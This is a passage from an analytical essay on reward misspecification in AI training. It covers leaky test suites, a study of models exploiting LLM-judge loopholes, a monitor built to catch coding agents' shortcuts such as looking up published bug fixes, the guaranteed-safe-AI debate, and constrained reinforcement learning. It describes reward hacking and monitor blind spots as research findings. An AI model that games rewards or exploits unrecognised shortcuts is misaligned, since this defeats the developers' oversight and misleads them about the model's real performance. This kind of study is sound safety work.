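Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, applied the same kind of comparison to a test suite that researchers use for training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and statistical tests before collecting the data. The suite, MBPP, has about three tests for each short Python task, and an extended version adds about 105. Before training, a model wrote 16 programs per task. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones.

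Zhang then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, with five runs of each. Under the original tests, leakier tasks had a larger share of false positives among rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

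Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main model and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. The audit can also miss leaks when it has few passing programs to examine. If half of the programs that pass a task's tests are wrong, a sample of four will contain no wrong ones about 6 percent of the time.

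The leaks did little measurable harm. Models trained on the original tests ended 0.2 percentage points behind on new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. Zhang limits these conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

Exploitation of other flaws can come to dominate a training run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers and determine the reward. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no mathematics. The same text can be accepted on most problems, whereas each wrong program in Zhang's study had to pass the tests for a particular task. This difference may explain why exploitation spread in Lyu, Zhao and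 Qin's study but not in Zhang's.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin predicted which flaw the model would exploit first by calculating the exposure of each kind of bad answer, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 4 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 20 percent of the time is rewarded about 2 times per step. A pattern that makes up only 0.3 percent of answers but that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is much more vulnerable to the second.

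Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12, and the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in 6. Predictions based on exposure, recorded before training, were correct in nine of ten further runs. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where a bad answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one in its group to receive a reward.

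The model almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. The experiment therefore tests the prediction but doesn't show how often exploitation would arise without this fine-tuning. This kind of audit also covers only the patterns somebody has listed, 14 in this case. Blocking the first pattern a model had exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, after which the model exploited a different pattern.

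### Finding faults during training

The Qwen Team trained coding agents on rewards from test suites and found that some agents passed by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix for a bug. Examining the final code would not reliably reveal these shortcuts, so the team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. Periodically during training, another agent reviewed recent attempts, and the team added any new kinds of shortcut to the monitor's list.

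These are the average results on three benchmarks, as percentages of attempts, with the total added here:

| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the monitor | 40.2 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| With the monitor | 60.5 | 0.6 | 61.1 |

The unmonitored agent looks better on the tests alone. The monitored agent is better if the monitor recognises most shortcuts. However, training and evaluation used the same monitor, so a shortcut it can't recognise would count as a clean pass.

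For web pages, the Qwen Team compared static judges, which look at code and screenshots, with an interactive judge, which carries out a list of clicks and other actions in a real browser and scores what happens. A static judge using a detailed checklist ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons, and training depends on individual answers. Models trained on static judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, the code stayed about the same length and test scores were higher.

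Judges that run code can introduce errors of their own. In one study, an agent assessed complete software projects, and its choices were compared with the results of the projects' original tests. The agent sometimes graded code without running it, repaired code before grading it, or excused failed tests. With instructions against these behaviors, along with other changes, it chose the best of up to four projects 67.4 percent of the time, up from 57.9 percent. A still more detailed set of rules lowered the rate to 59.6 percent.

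Users can notice omissions that no judge was told to look for. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 work sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled 20 percent of the users' responses to the assistant's work as negative and 3.5 percent as positive. A model trained with these labels to discourage rejected work and encourage approved work scored 28.1 percent on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 14.8 percent for a model trained only to imitate the same sessions.

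## Whether a fuller specification can close the gap

When someone notices an omission, the designers can add it to the specification and prove the code correct again. Some researchers argue that people, with help from AI, could write specifications good enough to guarantee safety. Critics answer that no specification of something like harm will ever be complete. Even if they are right, an incomplete specification could still support useful guarantees about what it does cover.

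### The case for writing more down

In the most ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), powerful AI systems would consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and search for the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them check that it includes every property they want.

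This goes well beyond reward functions, but several of its advantages also apply to them. People can read a written specification, argue about it, strengthen it and reuse it. Once someone realises that a gripper needs a limit on contact force, they can add that limit to the template for every later gripper. A proof also narrows the search when something goes wrong. If the gripper still breaks glasses after an engineer has proved that the reward code matches its formula, the team can skip the code and check the formula, the sensors and the training.

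A specification can start with easier requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is difficult to formalize, but they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. (Even this rule is incomplete, since a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.) A reward designer could similarly define a few forbidden outcomes exactly, without trying to describe everything good.

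Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a fully described finite machine, because checking every reachable state would either find a violation or prove the property.

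But the argument covers only the stated properties and the machine as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory cells change only when a program writes to them would be valid, but the attack would still work.

### World model, specification and verifier

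In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues set out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, not what the outputs lead to.

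That is nearly the difference between code-level and incentive-level properties. The framework, however, checks the AI system or its output rather than its reward. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter what reward the developers used or whether training found the best-scoring policy.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a bounded reward function as one kind of specification. They require the bound so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and then have no reason to push further. A bound alone doesn't achieve this. If the specification requires a robot's chance of causing a collision to stay below one in a million, a robot with a chance of one in two million has met it and gains nothing by lowering the chance further. A reward of 1 minus the chance of a collision is also bounded, but with that reward the robot can always gain a little more, perhaps by locking everyone out of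 the building.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of writing specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Engineers already routinely write level 3 specifications, which are hand-written and cover limited properties, for robots, drones and medical devices. Specifications for open-ended systems are much harder to write. Whether a chatbot's advice harms somebody can depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

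### Does the world fit into a model?

Engineers who have criticized these proposals object first to the world model. They argue that a proof works on symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive what will happen to a human body or a city. Even if such rules existed, they say, the prover would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that such data would be needed, since even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

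Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. For the gripper, these could be "the glass doesn't break", a formula with a force limit, the reward code and an actual glass. A proof that the code matches the formula connects the second and third levels. Somebody still has to show that the force limit protects the glass in the model, and that the glass in the model resembles the one on the table. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the original problem remains after adding a world model, which has just "moved it around a bit".

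Both sides repeatedly use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposal have since described a much narrower condition that an engineer can state exactly without knowing any biology. The machine must refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a regulator.

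The narrower condition answers the objection, but it requires somebody at the regulator to decide which sequences are dangerous, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. If the regulator signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it while complying fully with its specification. The guarantee would still provide substantial protection, because it would stop anyone who had no signature.

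A similar distinction applies in software. A programmer can specify that a program never overflows its own memory. Specifying that the program's requests never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database is far harder, because the specification would have to describe the other system, including faults that nobody has found. For the same reason, specifying that a reward function causes no damage is far harder than specifying that it equals a given formula.

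Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If it has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and the estimate is unlikely to include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

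They also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This shows at most that the AI could have such a model, perhaps in a form that no person can read. The paper itself says that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. It suggests that the model could instead allow each person a set of possible behaviours, with a proof covering all of them. That works if the set isn't too wide. If any pedestrian may jump in front of a car at any moment, the car can't move among pedestrians and keep its guarantee.

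Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. I think this is the best of the three replies. It also partly answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because moving a problem is progress if the new place is easier to inspect.

For example, the proof that the dirt robot leaves the floor clean depends on the bin being locked, which anyone can check. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers list the threats and examine them directly, but he supports formal verification as one method among several.

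The defenders can cite the history of bridge building. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this without a complete model of a bridge. Critics reply that design rules work because bridge builders want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could find a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. A reward-maximizing agent will exploit the same gaps if they raise its score, even if it doesn't want anything to fail.

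### Can a specification of harm be complete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that information theory rules out a complete specification of harm. Let H(O) be the average uncertainty, in bits, about whether something is harmful, and let I(O; I) be the amount by which the specification reduces it. Young's theorem is that

I(O; I) < H(O)

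whenever harm is at all ambiguous or dependent on context. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, together with the premise that harm is external to the specification. The standard theorem gives only "at most", which allows the two sides to be equal. The strict inequality therefore rests on the premise that no finite text settles every case. That is plausible, but it is a claim about harm that the mathematics doesn't establish.

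Even if the inequality holds, a specification that captures only part of the concept of harm can still prevent all harm. Suppose one possible action in ten is harmful, and a rule forbids two in ten, including all the harmful ones. The uncertainty about whether a random action is harmful is 0.47 bits, and learning whether the rule forbids it removes 0.27 bits. By Young's measure the rule captures 57 percent of the concept, yet a robot that obeys it does no harm and gives up only some harmless actions. The difficulty is knowing that the forbidden set contains every harmful action.

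Young doesn't dismiss partial guarantees, and proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives two more reasons for doubting that a specification can be complete. First, it conjectures that many tasks may need formal specifications of more than a million lines. For comparison, the EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages and is still far from formal. Second, designers don't know which specification people would prefer, and may not even know which they would prefer themselves. Better proof tools could help designers work with a long specification, but not decide what it should contain.

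*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a misspecified reward to a contract that fails to cover every situation. Such contracts between people are still useful, partly because law and custom fill in what the text omits. A carrier hired to deliver a crate knows not to damage property on the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A reward program has no such background, so the paper proposes research on AI that could fill the gaps as people do.

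Another way to deal with gaps in a specification is to keep revising it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) locates the weakness in closed, fixed specifications and explicitly doesn't claim that specification is useless. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for revision through rules about who may change the rules, such as a voting procedure. But revision depends on somebody noticing the fault in time, so it is little help if the first failure already causes serious harm.

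These arguments count heavily against the hope of perfecting a reward term by term, because by the hackability theorem almost any inexact proxy remains hackable when policies can be random. But a proof about a limited property, such as a prohibition, can still be useful. If an engineer proves that a robot never enters the server room, the robot will stay out even if the specification omits other things that matter.

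### Moving safety conditions out of the reward

A designer can therefore leave the reward to describe the task and state the safety conditions separately. In a constrained problem, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected return, C is the expected cost, such as the number of collisions, and d is the limit.

This can produce behaviour that no penalty would. The earlier delivery robot earns 1 point per step of moving, at a 0.2 percent risk of collision. If the penalty for a collision is below 500, the best policy always moves, and if it is above 500, the best policy never does. With a limit of one collision per 1,000 steps on average, the best policy moves on half the steps. The designer has to choose a tolerable collision rate, which is easier to discuss than a penalty in points.

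Adding a correct constraint can still make the outcome worse. The cleaning robot described earlier got a higher return from covering its dirt sensor (−1) than from cleaning the floor (−2.71). If it could also sweep the dirt into a heating vent in two steps, the return would be −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. If the designer then forbade covering the sensor, the best remaining policy would be sweeping dirt into the vent, which might start a fire.

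### A penalty and a proof in a cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this approach in a small environment. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty and one of which holds a bin. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and deliver it to the bin, or hide dirt under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to 24, while the true objective counts only deliveries.

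A neural network trained on the sensor's score, with potential-based shaping, learned to hide dirt and delivered none. Osei then defined a penalty of 1 for each covered cell, plus 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the episode ended, and subtracted twice this penalty from the training reward.

| Result of the final policy | Sensor reward only | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
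| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |

The difference between the agents can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents trained on a single layout.

The more interesting result is an identity. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so in every episode

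rise in sensor score = units delivered + total cost.

For the second agent, Osei reports 3 = 2 + 1. Since that agent covered nothing, the cost of 1 means it finished the episode still carrying dirt, although the paper describes its policy as free of both exploits. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Osei reports a rise of 2, but the score went from 20 to 23, a rise of 3.

Discounting may have weakened the penalty for undelivered dirt. Picking up a unit earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the end. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 14 steps away is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98. Ignoring shaping, a robot that can't find the bin therefore does slightly better by picking up dirt early and keeping it than by leaving it on the floor.

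A hard limit would avoid that calculation. If something stops the total cost from exceeding K, the identity guarantees that the number of units delivered is at least the rise in the sensor score minus K. With K = 0, all the dirt that disappears from view has gone into the bin. Osei proves this but does not train an agent under a hard limit.

The guarantee holds only if the penalty covers every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also raise its score by switching the sensor off, with no delivery and no penalty, the identity would be false. If there were a vase between the dirt and the bin, the identity would be true whether or not the robot broke the vase.

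### Contracts on a model's outputs

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) enforces hard constraints on programs that call language models. A planner, itself a language model, writes the program and attaches a contract to each call. A wrapper tests each call's output against its contract and retries the call if the output fails. If no output passes, the wrapper returns the result of a fallback program that provably meets the contract. A verifier then checks that the whole program satisfies the user's specification, assuming only that each call meets its contract.

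Unlike an incentive-level property, this guarantee holds for any setting of the model's parameters, so it covers every policy that training could produce. The developers can therefore keep training the model for a higher reward without invalidating the proof.

Banerjee and colleagues report no violations on any of their tasks, and better performance. On a set of Dafny problems, where the agent adds the annotations needed for a proof, 97.0 percent of programs verified, compared with 86.9 percent for the best alternative. On word problems that call for a symbolic expression, accuracy was 66.0 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for the best method that constrains the model's output during generation. They think the constraints help by eliminating bad candidate programs early.

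An 8-billion-parameter model passed 52.6 percent of the tasks on a test in which an agent handles airline customers' requests under the airline's rules. It failed the other 47.4 percent without breaking any of the formal rules. Banerjee and colleagues say that many programs can satisfy a specification and still be useless.

The users supply the specification and the programs that check it, and the proof assumes both are correct. Suppose an airline's written rules require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking but don't require it to mention the fee. An agent that never mentions the fee can still comply on every input. Under the weak Cowbell Packing contract, the wrapper would likewise accept either 0 or a correct answer.
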